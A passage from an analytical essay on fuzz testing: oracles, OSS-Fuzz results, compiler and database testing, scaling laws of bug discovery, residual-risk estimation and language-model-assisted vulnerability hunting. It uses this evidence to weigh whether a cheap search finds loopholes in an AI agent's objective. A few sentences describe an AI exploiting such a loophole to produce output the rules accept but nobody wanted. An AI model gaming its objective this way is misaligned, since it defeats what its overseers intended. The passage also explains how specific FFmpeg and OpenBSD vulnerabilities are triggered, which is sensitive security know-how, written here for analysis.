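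Checksums are harder than constants because the correct value changes with the protected bytes. The fuzzer therefore can't get the data and the checksum right separately, and splitting the comparison helps little. The usual answer is to avoid the problem, which *Program State Abstraction for Feedback-Driven Fuzz Testing using Likely Invariants* (2020) says can be done by removing the check from the program under test or by writing a mutator that understands the format. LLVM recommends switching such checks off in a special fuzzing build and gives the example of PNG, which has a checksum for every chunk of data. An input that crashes the altered program still needs a correct checksum before it can crash the real one, but anyone can calculate an ordinary checksum afterwards.

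Long sequences of states cause a different difficulty, because the fuzzer may already have covered all the code involved. Suppose a fault appears only on the thousandth pass through a loop. AFL's highest range for repeats is "128 or more", so it can't detect progress from the count between the 128th pass and the thousandth. It can also miss the order of events, since it records moves between neighbouring blocks and not the whole route. Network protocols add a further difficulty because they require replies that depend on earlier messages. A practitioner's post, *The difference between block-based fuzzing and AFL*, argues that AFL-like fuzzers excel at files because "Files don't do computation", and recommends another design for protocols with challenges, checksums and encryption.

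A compiler can split comparisons without anyone understanding the program, whereas dictionaries, grammars and removed checksums rely on what people already know. A fault found with their help is therefore weaker evidence that search without understanding is enough.

### What OSS-Fuzz has found

The largest public record of the method comes from OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google started in December 2016 for open-source software. Each project needs a fuzz target, a short function that passes the fuzzer's bytes to the code being tested. According to *Raise or Check?* (2026), the service by default rebuilds each project once a day, fuzzes it, and checks that old bugs haven't come back. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026) reports that more than 99% of the projects use libFuzzer, alone or with other fuzzers.

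Within five months of its launch, OSS-Fuzz had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, 264 of them potential security vulnerabilities (Google's *OSS-Fuzz*, 2017). By May 2025, the date of the latest detailed totals on its project page, the service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. The number of projects had reached 1,320 by August 2025, according to *Raise or Check?*.

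Research outside the project's own publicity found a similar scale. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) collected 72,660 reports of bugs and vulnerabilities in 1,201 projects from the service's issue tracker. Of these, 56,173 were marked "Fixed", which is evidence that they described real faults, since maintainers had little reason to fix so many harmless ones.

The fuzzers need little understanding of the code, but they use a lot of computation. In 2017 the service was already running 10 trillion test inputs a day. Spread evenly over 47 projects, that is about 210 billion inputs per project per day, roughly 2,500 times what a single fuzzer makes at 1,000 runs a second. Böhme and Falk report that Google used more than 25,000 machines to fuzz its own and open-source software, and found that each additional bug tends to take more computation than the last. The totals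 therefore don't show how many of the faults a modest computing budget would have found.

They don't isolate the effect of coverage feedback either. OSS-Fuzz also relies on hand-written fuzz targets, sample files and tools that detect memory errors, and there is no matching service without feedback to compare it with. The "bad!" calculation and the GNU patch test are better evidence about feedback itself, while OSS-Fuzz shows that the combination works on a wide range of real software.

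Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, announced that OSS-Fuzz would pass memory-safety faults in C and C++ projects to CodeMender, a Google DeepMind AI agent that writes and tests a patch. They explained that finding more vulnerabilities had increased the burden on maintainers, who until then had to develop the fixes themselves.

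## How a tester recognises a failure

A fuzzer can find only the faults detected by its oracle, the check that decides whether a run counts as a failure. In the Wisconsin studies, the oracle was a script that checked for crashes and hangs. Such a check would not have detected a fault that made djpeg decode every photograph upside down, even after millions of runs.

Suppose a fault occurs on a fraction p of inputs, and the oracle detects a fraction d of those occurrences. The chance of finding the fault in n independent tests is then 1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ. If d is zero, testing never finds the fault, even if it occurs on one input in ten. A better oracle can therefore expose new faults even if the search stays the same.

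### Crashes and memory errors

A crash is the easiest failure to check for, because the operating system reports it. But many memory errors don't cause a crash. When the utility cb ran past the end of its 200-character array, it overwrote whatever came next in memory, and it crashed only if the damage mattered. A memory sanitizer catches many of these errors by adding checks to the program's memory accesses and stopping the run as soon as an access goes outside the space reserved for it.

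A 2026 blog post, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents had written in the language Lean. The test used AFL++ with AddressSanitizer and several other checkers. Sixteen fuzzers made 105.8 million runs in about 19 hours and exposed one memory error. It was in Lean's runtime, the support code that every Lean program depends on.

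To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n. A 156-byte ZIP file could set n to 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. The sum then wrapped round to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and tried to read far more data into them. If the file is short, the overflow is small and may do no visible harm, so a tester who waits for a crash could miss it.

### Stated properties

A sanitizer works on almost any program because its checks don't depend on what the program is for. For the same reason, it can't catch a wrong answer. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) describes a tool for Haskell programs that has programmers specify correct behaviour as properties, statements that should hold for every input. The tool tests each property on 100 random inputs by default.

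Reversing two joined lists should give the same result as reversing each list and joining them in the opposite order. If the programmer forgets to swap the order when writing this property, QuickCheck can refute it on its first try with the lists [2] and [−2, 1]. Reversing the joined list gives [1, −2, 2], but reversing each list and joining them in the original order gives [2, 1, −2].

In one case study, Claessen and Hughes tested two programs they had written to look for contradictions in logical formulas, one much more complicated than the other. The property they tested was that the two programs gave compatible answers. About 30 seconds of testing exposed three bugs, all caused by unstated assumptions about the input, such as that no clause would contain the same term twice. Their tool, QuickCheck, was about 300 lines long, and programmers have since rebuilt it for around 40 languages.

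Properties can also be wrong. Claessen and Hughes found that their mistakes were split roughly evenly between the programs, the properties and the code that generated the tests. Passing the tests can also be weak evidence that a program is correct. When they tested a function that inserts an item into a sorted list, they counted only the random lists that happened to be sorted, and 81 of those 100 lists had at most one element. In another case study, over 95% of the counted tests were of one trivial kind until they wrote a better generator.

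### Programs that should agree

It would be very hard to write down a property that covers every correct translation by a C compiler. A tester can instead give the same source program to several compilers and compare the results, a method called differential testing. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes doing this with Csmith, a generator of random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its variables. If the compiled versions print different checksums, at least one compiler is wrong, and a majority vote usually shows which.

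The comparison between compilers is fair only if the program has a single correct meaning. The C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, which compilers may legitimately handle differently. Csmith is 40,000 lines long, and most of its complexity comes from the need to avoid these behaviours. The search is blind, but the generator contains a great deal of knowledge about C, so the study is weaker evidence that search works without understanding than the Wisconsin tests were.

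Over three years the team reported more than 325 bugs to 11 compiler teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The commercial compilers did both within a few hours of testing. A version of GCC shipped with Ubuntu Linux compiled a comparison of 1 with 255 so that 1 came out greater. GCC's developers gave 25 of the reported bugs their highest priority, the level for bugs that block a release.

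The team also ran a million random programs through successive versions of GCC and LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. The table gives the oldest and newest version of each.

| Compiler version | Rate of compiler crashes | Rate of wrong code |
|---|---|---|
| GCC 3.0.0 | 9.1% | 0.042% |
| GCC 4.5.0 | 0.0003% | 0.0054% |
| LLVM 1.9 | 4.6% | 0.21% |
| LLVM 2.8 | 0.0022% | 0.0002% |

A tester who checked GCC 4.5.0 only for crashes would have seen about three failures per million programs. Comparing the programs' outputs exposed about 54 more. Both compilers improved a lot, partly because their developers were fixing the bugs Csmith had found, so the newest failure rates may understate how many bugs remain.

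Csmith's programs exposed bugs that the compilers' own test suites had missed, even though they ran hardly any compiler code that the suites didn't already run. Yang and colleagues attribute Csmith's success partly to its unusual combinations of C features. A fuzzer that started from the same suites and kept only inputs that reached new lines would probably have discarded most of these programs.

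Differential testing misses any mistake that all the compilers share. Such mistakes seem to have been uncommon here, since the team never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a test.

### Queries that should agree

If there is only one program to test, the tester can compare results from different runs of it. SQLancer, a tool for testing database systems, does this by running queries whose results must be related in a known way. One of its methods splits a query into parts. Suppose a table has 100 customers. Each customer's age is under 30, not under 30, or unknown, so three queries for those groups must return 100 rows in total. If they return 99, the database has missed a row, and the tester can detect this without knowing which customers belong in each group.

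*SQLaser* (2024) describes another of SQLancer's methods, which rewrites a query that the database would optimise into an unoptimised one with the same meaning. SQLancer's original method picks a row and builds a query that has to return it. Logic bugs are faults that produce a wrong result without a crash. According to *DIRT* (2026), the original method has found at least 121 of them, the split queries 77 and the unoptimised rewrites 51.

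*Testing Database Engines via Pivoted Query Synthesis* (2020) introduced the containment check. The researchers typically ran their tool, SQLancer, on SQLite, MySQL or PostgreSQL for between a few seconds and a day before reporting what it had found. Earlier query generators and fuzzers, including AFL, could detect only crashes in these systems. *Detecting Logic Bugs of Join Optimizations in DBMS* (2026) notes that SQLancer was designed for queries on a single table, and that it misses many bugs in queries that combine several tables, even after being extended to handle them.

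An AI that exploits a loophole keeps running and returns an output that the rules accept but nobody wanted. The compiler and database results matter for the argument from fuzzing because wrong answers from working software are a closer parallel to this than crashes are.

### The compiler that Csmith could not break

Yang and colleagues also tested CompCert, a C compiler whose developers had written computer-checked proofs that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. They spent about six CPU-years on it, compared with a little over two on the million-program experiment. That experiment covered 21 versions of GCC and LLVM and took about a week and a half on 20 four-core machines.

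Csmith found six similar bugs in CompCert's front end, the part that reads the source code, which the proofs did not yet cover. One of them made version 1.6 get a comparison with −1 wrong. Two more bugs arose because the formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted the requirement that a certain number fit into 16 bits. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, caught the resulting bad code. Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in the verified optimising stages, although it had found large numbers of them in those stages of other compilers. CompCert's main developer then extended the proofs to more of the front end. By early 2011 the development version was the only compiler in the study in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors.

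Csmith's tests found wrong-code bugs in the unverified part of CompCert and none in the verified part, which is strong evidence against treating edge cases as an automatic result of complexity. This comparison is better than one between CompCert and GCC, which can't isolate the effect of proof because the two compilers differ in other ways and CompCert handles only a subset of C. Csmith didn't generate floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, among other things, so even the result for the verified part covers only some of the language.

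The lean-zip test had a similar outcome. The program's proofs include a theorem that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. The 105.8 million runs exposed no memory errors in the verified code. If the runs had been independent, that would put the failure rate for such errors below about 3 in 100 million, with 95% confidence. This result is probably due in part to Lean itself, which rules out many memory errors even in unverified code. Besides the error in the runtime, the fuzzers found a crash in the code that reads ZIP archives, which no theorem covered. That code used the size written in the file without checking it and tried to reserve several exabytes of memory.

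Premise 1 of the argument from fuzzing, that cheap search finds edge cases in complex systems, therefore holds for software that people build in the ordinary way, which is nearly all software. But people can also build complex software in which the same search finds almost nothing, if they can state exactly what the software should do and are willing to do the work of proving that it does it.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

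Formal verification used to take years of expert work, but it now takes less. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries from their compiled code. The project, a collaboration with the company Theorem, also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

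EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 of the entry points that OSS-Fuzz uses to feed inputs to these libraries. For every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could only ever cover a tiny fraction of them. Within the limits of the proof, p is zero, so np stays at zero however long the search runs.

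An image decoder could return a blank picture for every file and still exit normally, and the proofs don't cover code that the chosen entry points don't reach. They apply to programs compiled for RISC-V and running in a mathematical model of the processor and Linux. The same library compiled for x86 is different machine code and needs its own proof. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented the first published proof to cover a complete Linux process running a program of this kind on x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used.

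Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, objects to the phrase "formally verified software" and would rather people named the properties they had proved. A bug report is easy for a person to check. A proof covers every case, but a mistake in the definitions, the machine model or the proof checker can invalidate it, so people still have to examine those. He adds that some software, such as a user interface, has no single definition of correctness to prove. An AI's objective may well lack one too. Proving that the objective had no loopholes would require a precise definition of what people wanted from the AI, and anyone who had that definition could have used it as the objective.

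### The cost of checking

Fuzzing takes little effort partly because nobody looks at most of the runs. If a person needed ten seconds to judge each result, judging the 86.4 million runs that a fuzzer can make in a day would take 27 years without a break. The person could judge 2,880 runs in an eight-hour day. That would give a 94% chance of catching a fault that causes a failure in one run in a thousand, but only a 0.3% chance of catching one that causes a failure in one run in a million.

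An oracle's accuracy matters as much as its speed. At 1,000 runs per second, an oracle that wrongly flags one run in a million produces about 86 false alarms a day. A fault with a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ adds slightly less than one real report a day, so a tester has to check about a hundred reports to find it.

An oracle that runs quickly may still be hard to invent. *DIRT* notes that each new SQLancer oracle has amounted to a significant research contribution, and that connecting the tool to another database system takes a lot of hand-written code. Testers do this work once and can then check millions of runs with almost no further effort. An AI agent that ranks its plans by a computed score can also check them quickly, although the score may not match what people want.

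When people have to judge the results, they soon become the bottleneck. On its vulnerability disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities that its models had found in open-source software by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and judged 94.2% of those to be real. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" even with so few false alarms.

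Logic bugs make this problem worse, because they often break rules that nobody has written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find these bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. A model that can infer the missing rule could do some of the judging that people do now, but its mistakes would cause false alarms, which a crash detector mostly avoids.

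## How the yield falls as the search gets bigger

Even when an oracle can check every run with almost no effort, a longer search brings diminishing returns. Böhme and Falk measured how quickly returns diminish by fuzzing nearly 300 open-source programs for more than four CPU-years in total. They ran libFuzzer for six hours at a time on 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz and on 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability, from a Google test suite. They also ran AFL for at least four days on each of six other programs. For the OSS-Fuzz programs, they did not use the projects' own sample files, because a fuzzer that started from those files often stopped making progress almost at once.

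### Same bugs faster, new bugs dearer

The results fit two empirical laws. More machines find the same bugs proportionally faster, so doubling the machines halves the time. But finding more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines. If a tester needs twice the machines to find one more bug in a day, two more take four times as many and ten more take 1,024 times as many. For the known vulnerabilities in the Google suite, the number found rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of the machines, and a straight line accounted for at least 97% of the variation.

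Böhme and Falk simulated extra machines by dividing the times recorded in their existing runs, so that six hours on one machine stood in for 45 minutes on eight. The proportional speed-up follows from this method, since dividing each recorded time by eight makes everything happen eight times sooner. The exponential growth in the machines needed to find more new bugs is a real finding, because the rescaling doesn't determine how many new bugs appear between the first hour and the sixth.

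The method also assumes that every machine gets every saved input immediately, which makes the results optimistic. In a small test with 32 fuzzers that did not share their saved inputs, coverage grew only slightly faster than with 32 blind fuzzers.

With AFL, the returns sometimes fell even faster. On the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. On the XML library libxml2, however, returns improved for a while, with coverage rising suddenly after a slow start. When Böhme and Falk extended those runs to 90 days, they found two straight-line phases with different slopes. This may be because AFL got past a roadblock and into code it had not been able to reach. Liyanage and colleagues, cited in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, also found that coverage grows logarithmically in long campaigns.

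### Why each doubling finds about the same number

Böhme and Falk explain the pattern with a model of a blind fuzzer. Fault i has a failure rate pᵢ, so n inputs find it with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding these probabilities over all the faults gives the expected number of distinct faults found:

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

The expected number of faults found depends only on n, the number of inputs tested, so a tester with twice as many machines can expect to find the same number in half the time.

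The cost of new faults depends on how the failure rates are spread. Suppose a program has 30 faults. One input in 2 triggers the first fault, one in 4 the second, one in 8 the third, and so on down to about one in a billion for the thirtieth. The formula then gives:

| Inputs (n) | Time at 1,000 runs a second | Expected faults found |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 second | 10.3 |
| 2,048 | 2 seconds | 11.3 |
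| 4,096 | 4 seconds | 12.3 |
| About 1 million (2²⁰) | 17 minutes | 20.3 |
| About 2 million (2²¹) | 35 minutes | 21.3 |
| About 1 billion (2³⁰) | 12 days | 29.5 |

After 1,024 inputs, the fuzzer has almost certainly found the first seven faults and has less than a 2% chance of having found any particular fault beyond the fifteenth. Doubling the number of inputs raises each fault's chance of being found to roughly what the next easier fault's chance was before, so the fuzzer finds about one more fault. If the list of faults continued in the same way, finding 40 of them would take about 35 years.

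The law fails if all the faults are equally hard to find. If 30 faults are each triggered by one input in 1,024, then 1,024 inputs would find about 19 of them and 8,192 would almost certainly find them all. Böhme and Falk ran simulations with failure rates spread over 32 doublings, and with 1,000 simulated faults the curve was nearly straight. They conclude that real faults must be spread in much the same way. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because their vulnerability data cover only five to eight doublings, and a less even spread could also produce a curve that looks straight over so short a range.

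A plausible reason for such a spread is that each extra condition a fault needs makes it many times harder to hit at random. Kuhn and colleagues found that faults in real failure reports needed one to six conditions, so the chances of hitting them would range over several orders of magnitude. The model doesn't include coverage feedback, but the measured curves for AFL and libFuzzer mostly had a similar shape.

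Böhme and Falk expect a short campaign to find most of the vulnerabilities in a program that nobody has fuzzed, and a security practitioner they quote concludes that "fuzzing everything a little" is very worthwhile. The exponential growth in the number of machines needed can also protect a program that someone has already fuzzed heavily. In Böhme and Falk's example, Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it uses 2.5 million for a month and finds five more critical ones. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need about 250 million machines to find another five in a month. But the attacker might have a better fuzzer. Other practitioners pointed out to Böhme and Falk that better mutations or feedback can make a bug orders of magnitude easier to find.

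### Estimating what a clean campaign has missed

Even when a fuzzer has found no failures, the next input may still cause one, and the chance of this is called the residual risk. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) estimates it with a method from ecology. An ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest never catches every species, but the number of species caught only once gives a good idea of how much is still missing. In Böhme's version, each input is an insect and the path it takes through the program is its species.

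The estimate itself comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on it while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. If f₁ is the number of paths that exactly one input has taken, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about

f₁ / n.

If a random input takes path i with probability pᵢ, the chance that exactly one of n inputs takes it is npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing over all paths gives the expected number of paths taken exactly once, and dividing that by n gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. The chance that the next input takes an unseen path is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, which is almost the same when the paths are rare. The tester can therefore estimate this chance by dividing the number of paths seen exactly once by n, without knowing how many paths exist or how likely each one is.

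Böhme tried this on a week-long AFL run against the image decoder djpeg. After 12 hours, AFL had run 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was 447 / 63,600,000, or about 7 in a million, and the expected wait for a new path was about a minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once. The estimate had fallen to about 8 in 10 million, and the expected wait had risen to 15 minutes.

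AFL found no crashes all week. An input that caused the first crash would count as a new species, so the chance of a crash on the next input could be no higher than the chance of finding a new species. For a blind fuzzer, 124.8 million runs without a crash would give an even tighter upper limit of about 2.4 in 100 million, with 95% confidence. But both limits assume that the fuzzer draws every input from the same distribution, and AFL doesn't, because it uses coverage feedback to choose inputs.

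In the program that checks for "bad!" one character at a time, the chance of a crash on the next try jumps from zero to 1 in 4,096 once the fuzzer has saved an input that begins with "bad". A tester can't predict this jump from earlier runs. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this problem adaptive bias. They found that estimates designed for blind fuzzing substantially understate the risk when a fuzzer uses coverage feedback. A tester who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer before the real risk is that low.

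The estimate can also be too high, because testers often count pieces of code instead of whole paths, and one input can reach a thousand new pieces at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth run enters a long, rarely used part of a program. The number of pieces seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate becomes 1,021 / 100 = 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece. Three runs do, so the estimate becomes 3%. In tests on eight programs, the typical error of the new estimate was a fifth of the old one's.

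Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, doubts that such statistics can work for fuzzing. He argues that if a fuzzer runs for 300 hours and finds no vulnerabilities, it is unclear what anyone should believe about how many remain. He also doubts that testers can use the method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, which is to take two samples and count the fish caught in both. He says that testers often can't tell whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability, and that the method needs independent samples, which fuzzing does not provide.

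Böhme's estimate is less affected by the difficulty of telling crashes apart, because it counts paths and doesn't need any crashes. The lack of independence is a real problem, as adaptive bias shows. Spring's point about the number of vulnerabilities is also a good one, because residual risk can be low even when a great many remain. A thousand undiscovered faults, each with a failure rate of 10⁻¹², would together add one in a billion to the risk. At 1,000 runs a second, a blind fuzzer would hit one of them about every 12 days.

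An attacker may also choose inputs in a different way from the tester's fuzzer. Böhme allows for this by limiting the estimates in *STADS* to inputs that the fuzzer could generate, and his *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018) adds that they cover only the kinds of failure that the oracle can recognise. A campaign that finds no bugs is therefore decent evidence that more of the same search will find little, but much weaker evidence that the program has few bugs.

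### Eight vulnerabilities out of 54

In *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery*, Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared more of the same search with a different kind of search, and this time they did use more processors. They studied Java, which prevents most memory errors. Serious Java vulnerabilities often involve sensitive calls, such as those that run an operating-system command or open a file. An attacker needs an input that reaches the call and makes it do something harmful.

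The team collected 54 such vulnerabilities in 22 open-source projects. Nineteen were publicly known, and 20 came from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition held by the US defence research agency DARPA. The researchers planted the other 15, modelling them on real vulnerabilities. They then ran Jazzer, a leading Java fuzzer that uses coverage feedback and detects when an input misuses a sensitive call.

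Jazzer reached 26 of the vulnerable calls and triggered 8 vulnerabilities when it ran on 3 processor cores for 12 hours per target. When it ran on 50 cores for 24 hours, it reached 29 calls and still triggered 8 vulnerabilities. The larger run used 33 times as much computing time, or about five doublings. If each doubling had found one more vulnerability, the larger run would have triggered 13. Half the targets had reached 95% of their maximum coverage within 15 minutes.

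Fleischer and colleagues found that in 25 of the larger run's 46 failures, Jazzer never reached the vulnerable call. In the other 21, it reached the call but did not trigger the vulnerability. They attributed 18 of those 21 to complicated requirements, such as an XML file containing the right types or a file path that bypasses a filter. In two others, the feedback could not guide the fuzzer through a long enough sequence, and in the last there was no feedback for the call.

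One of the competition's examples contains a planted back door. It opens only if a web request has a header with a particular name and a value whose SHA-256 hash matches that of a certain phrase. An almost correct phrase gives a completely different hash, so a fuzzer can't approach the answer in steps. But the phrase is written in the source code, so anyone who reads the code can copy it.

The team's own system, Gondar, combines Jazzer with language models that read code. It first lists the sensitive calls in a program and discards those that look impossible to exploit. With GPT-5, this cut 8,262 calls to 383 while keeping 52 of the 54 vulnerable ones. One agent then reads the code that leads to each remaining call and writes a short script to generate an input that should reach it. If the input doesn't reach the call, the agent learns how far it got and tries again. Another agent takes inputs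 that have reached a call and tries to turn them into working exploits. Jazzer runs at the same time, mutating the agents' inputs and passing on any of its own that reach a sensitive call.

Gondar had the same 3 cores and 12 hours for fuzzing as the smaller Jazzer run. The costs below are the team's estimate for renting processors plus the language model fees.

| Set-up | Vulnerabilities triggered | Total cost | Cost per vulnerability |
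|---|---|---|---|
| Jazzer, 3 cores for 12 hours | 8 | $98 | $12 |
| Jazzer, 50 cores for 24 hours | 8 | $3,264 | $408 |
| Gondar with GPT-OSS-120B | 29 | $148 | $5 |
| Gondar with GLM-5 | 35 | $392 | $11 |
| Gondar with GPT-5 | 37 | $2,429 | $66 |
| Gondar with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | $3,051 | $74 |

The small Jazzer run was good value for the vulnerabilities it could find, and cost about as much per vulnerability as Gondar with GLM-5. The larger run cost $3,166 more and found no additional vulnerabilities. Gondar also has diminishing returns. It found six more vulnerabilities with Gemini 2.5 Pro than with GLM-5, at about $443 for each additional one.

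The fuzzer remained useful alongside the language models. Seven vulnerabilities turned up only when the GPT-5 agents and Jazzer ran together. In the Apache project ZooKeeper, for example, an agent built an archive file that was almost a working exploit, and Jazzer's random changes turned it into one. A simpler agent without a fuzzer triggered at most 16 of the 54 vulnerabilities, even though the team told it where each vulnerable call was.

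In *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*, a Team Atlanta blog post about the results, Gondar's developers write: "This isn't a resource gap. It's a semantic gap." That fits their benchmark results, but the 54 vulnerabilities are not a random sample of the faults in Java software. The competition and the researchers chose or built many of them, so Jazzer's 15% success rate may not hold elsewhere. The comparison between the tools is more reliable because they were all tested on the same vulnerabilities. The models are also unlikely to have simply remembered the answers, since 32 of the 54 vulnerabilities were not public at any of the disclosed training cutoff dates.

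Eleven vulnerabilities were missed by every version of Gondar. Most needed unusual or nested file formats, such as image data inside a web page, and some also needed several interactions in the right order. Newer models would probably find some of these, but in this study even a search guided by a good deal of understanding did not find everything.

Premise 1 of the argument from fuzzing therefore holds in a limited form. A small search soon finds some edge cases in most complex software, but it stalls well short of finding them all. The early finds are sufficient for the argument, since an agent can go wrong with just one loophole. But they are the edge cases that the search hits most often, which need not be the most extreme or the most harmful. Someone who fears a particular extreme solution would still have to show that a small search is likely to reach it.

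## How many faults years of fuzzing have left behind

The Java study could count what Jazzer missed because the researchers already knew where the 54 vulnerabilities were. Nobody has a list of all the faults in ordinary software. In 2026, language models began to find large numbers of faults by reading the source code of programs that testers had fuzzed for years. These finds are a partial substitute for a full list, because any old fault among them is one the fuzzers missed.

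*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these searches, run with an Anthropic model. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container and ask the model to find a security vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where a fault might be, runs the program to check, and writes a report with an input that triggers the fault. Each run concentrates on a different source file so that hundreds of runs don't all find the same fault. The files that the model ranked as most likely to contain bugs go first. A final run filters out reports that are wrong or trivial.

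The team also tried the model on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, running it once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points. It produced 595 crashes in the two mildest of five severity grades, and a few more severe ones. Several entry points may lead to the same fault, so the number of distinct faults could be lower, but it is still large for software that OSS-Fuzz tests continuously.

### A video frame with 65,536 slices

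Nearly every major service that handles video uses the FFmpeg library to decode it. Researchers have fuzzed FFmpeg with millions of files and have written papers on how to fuzz media libraries. Mythos Preview still found a 16-year-old fault in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a very common video format.

An H.264 frame consists of blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, grouped into slices. When the decoder smooths the edges between blocks, it sometimes has to look at a neighbouring block, but only if both blocks are in the same slice. It therefore keeps a table of which slice each position in the frame belongs to. The entries are 16-bit numbers, and FFmpeg first fills the table with the highest possible value, 65,535, to mean "no slice here yet". But the counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits and no upper limit. If a frame has 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, the last one is number 65,535, the same value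 that marks an empty position. The decoder can then treat an empty position as a neighbouring block in that slice and write outside its memory.

Real video has a handful of slices per frame, so a fuzzer's sample files come nowhere near 65,536. Coverage feedback helps only at the beginning, because AFL groups all repeat counts from 128 upwards and so can't distinguish a file with 256 slices from one with 128. Getting from 128 to 65,536 takes nine more doublings, and AFL would not save any of the files in between for having more slices. If a random change had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doubling the number of valid slices, nine doublings in a row would take about 10²⁷ tries. The one in a thousand is only a guess, but a much more generous figure would still leave the fault out of reach.

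Someone reading the code can skip all these steps, because the 16-bit table, the unlimited counter and the marker value are all in the source. Anyone who notices that they clash can write a short script to generate the file. The mistake with the marker dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability, though Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit. The search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs, cost roughly $10,000 and also found several other important vulnerabilities.

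### An acknowledgement that should be impossible

The oldest fault the team described had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It was in the code for TCP, the protocol that most internet connections use to deliver data reliably. TCP numbers the bytes it sends, and if some go missing, the receiver can acknowledge the ranges that did arrive. The sender keeps a list of the holes, so if the receiver has acknowledged bytes 1–10 and 15–20, the list contains one hole, from 11 to 14.

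A new acknowledgement can delete a hole by covering it, and can add another at the end of the list. If a single acknowledgement deletes the only hole and then adds another, OpenBSD tries to attach the new hole to an entry that no longer exists, and the machine crashes. In the example, this looks impossible because the acknowledged range would have to start at byte 11 or lower to delete the hole, but above byte 20 to add one.

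Both conditions can appear true because OpenBSD compares two byte numbers by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result. The numbers have 32 bits and wrap round to zero after about 4.3 billion, so the sign is reliable only when they are less than 2³¹ apart, as real ones always are. But OpenBSD checked that the end of the range was plausible and didn't check the start, so an attacker could choose a start about 2³¹ away from the real numbers. The comparisons would then place that start both below 11 and above 20.

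In this example, only nine of the 4.3 billion possible starting numbers satisfy both comparisons, because the count equals the distance from the start of the hole to the highest acknowledged byte (20 − 11). A greater distance makes the fault easier to hit. At 10,000 bytes, about one starting number in 430,000 would work, and a fuzzer making 1,000 tries a second could make that many in seven minutes. However, the fuzzer would first need to open a connection, get the other machine to send data, and acknowledge just enough of it to leave exactly one hole. A stream of random packets would almost never do all of that, and the fuzzer would get no sign that it was close to a crash. Someone reading the source code, by contrast, can see both comparisons and the missing check.

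The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this fault cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Anthropic chose which faults to describe. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April 2026 essay in Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie called them "a highlight reel of spectacular successes" and complained that Anthropic had not published the model's rate of false alarms. The complaint was fair at the time, though outside firms have since confirmed the great majority of the reports they reviewed. The essay also mentions that the security company Aisle reproduced many of the examples with smaller, cheaper public models. This suggests that the most powerful models aren't always necessary, although a fault is easier to find after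 someone has announced it.

### Old faults in code that fuzzers already ran

Some faults survive because no fuzz target exercises the faulty code in the right way. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) reported 26 new vulnerabilities in OSS-Fuzz projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. A language model wrote or improved the fuzz targets, and the fuzzers then ran the search.

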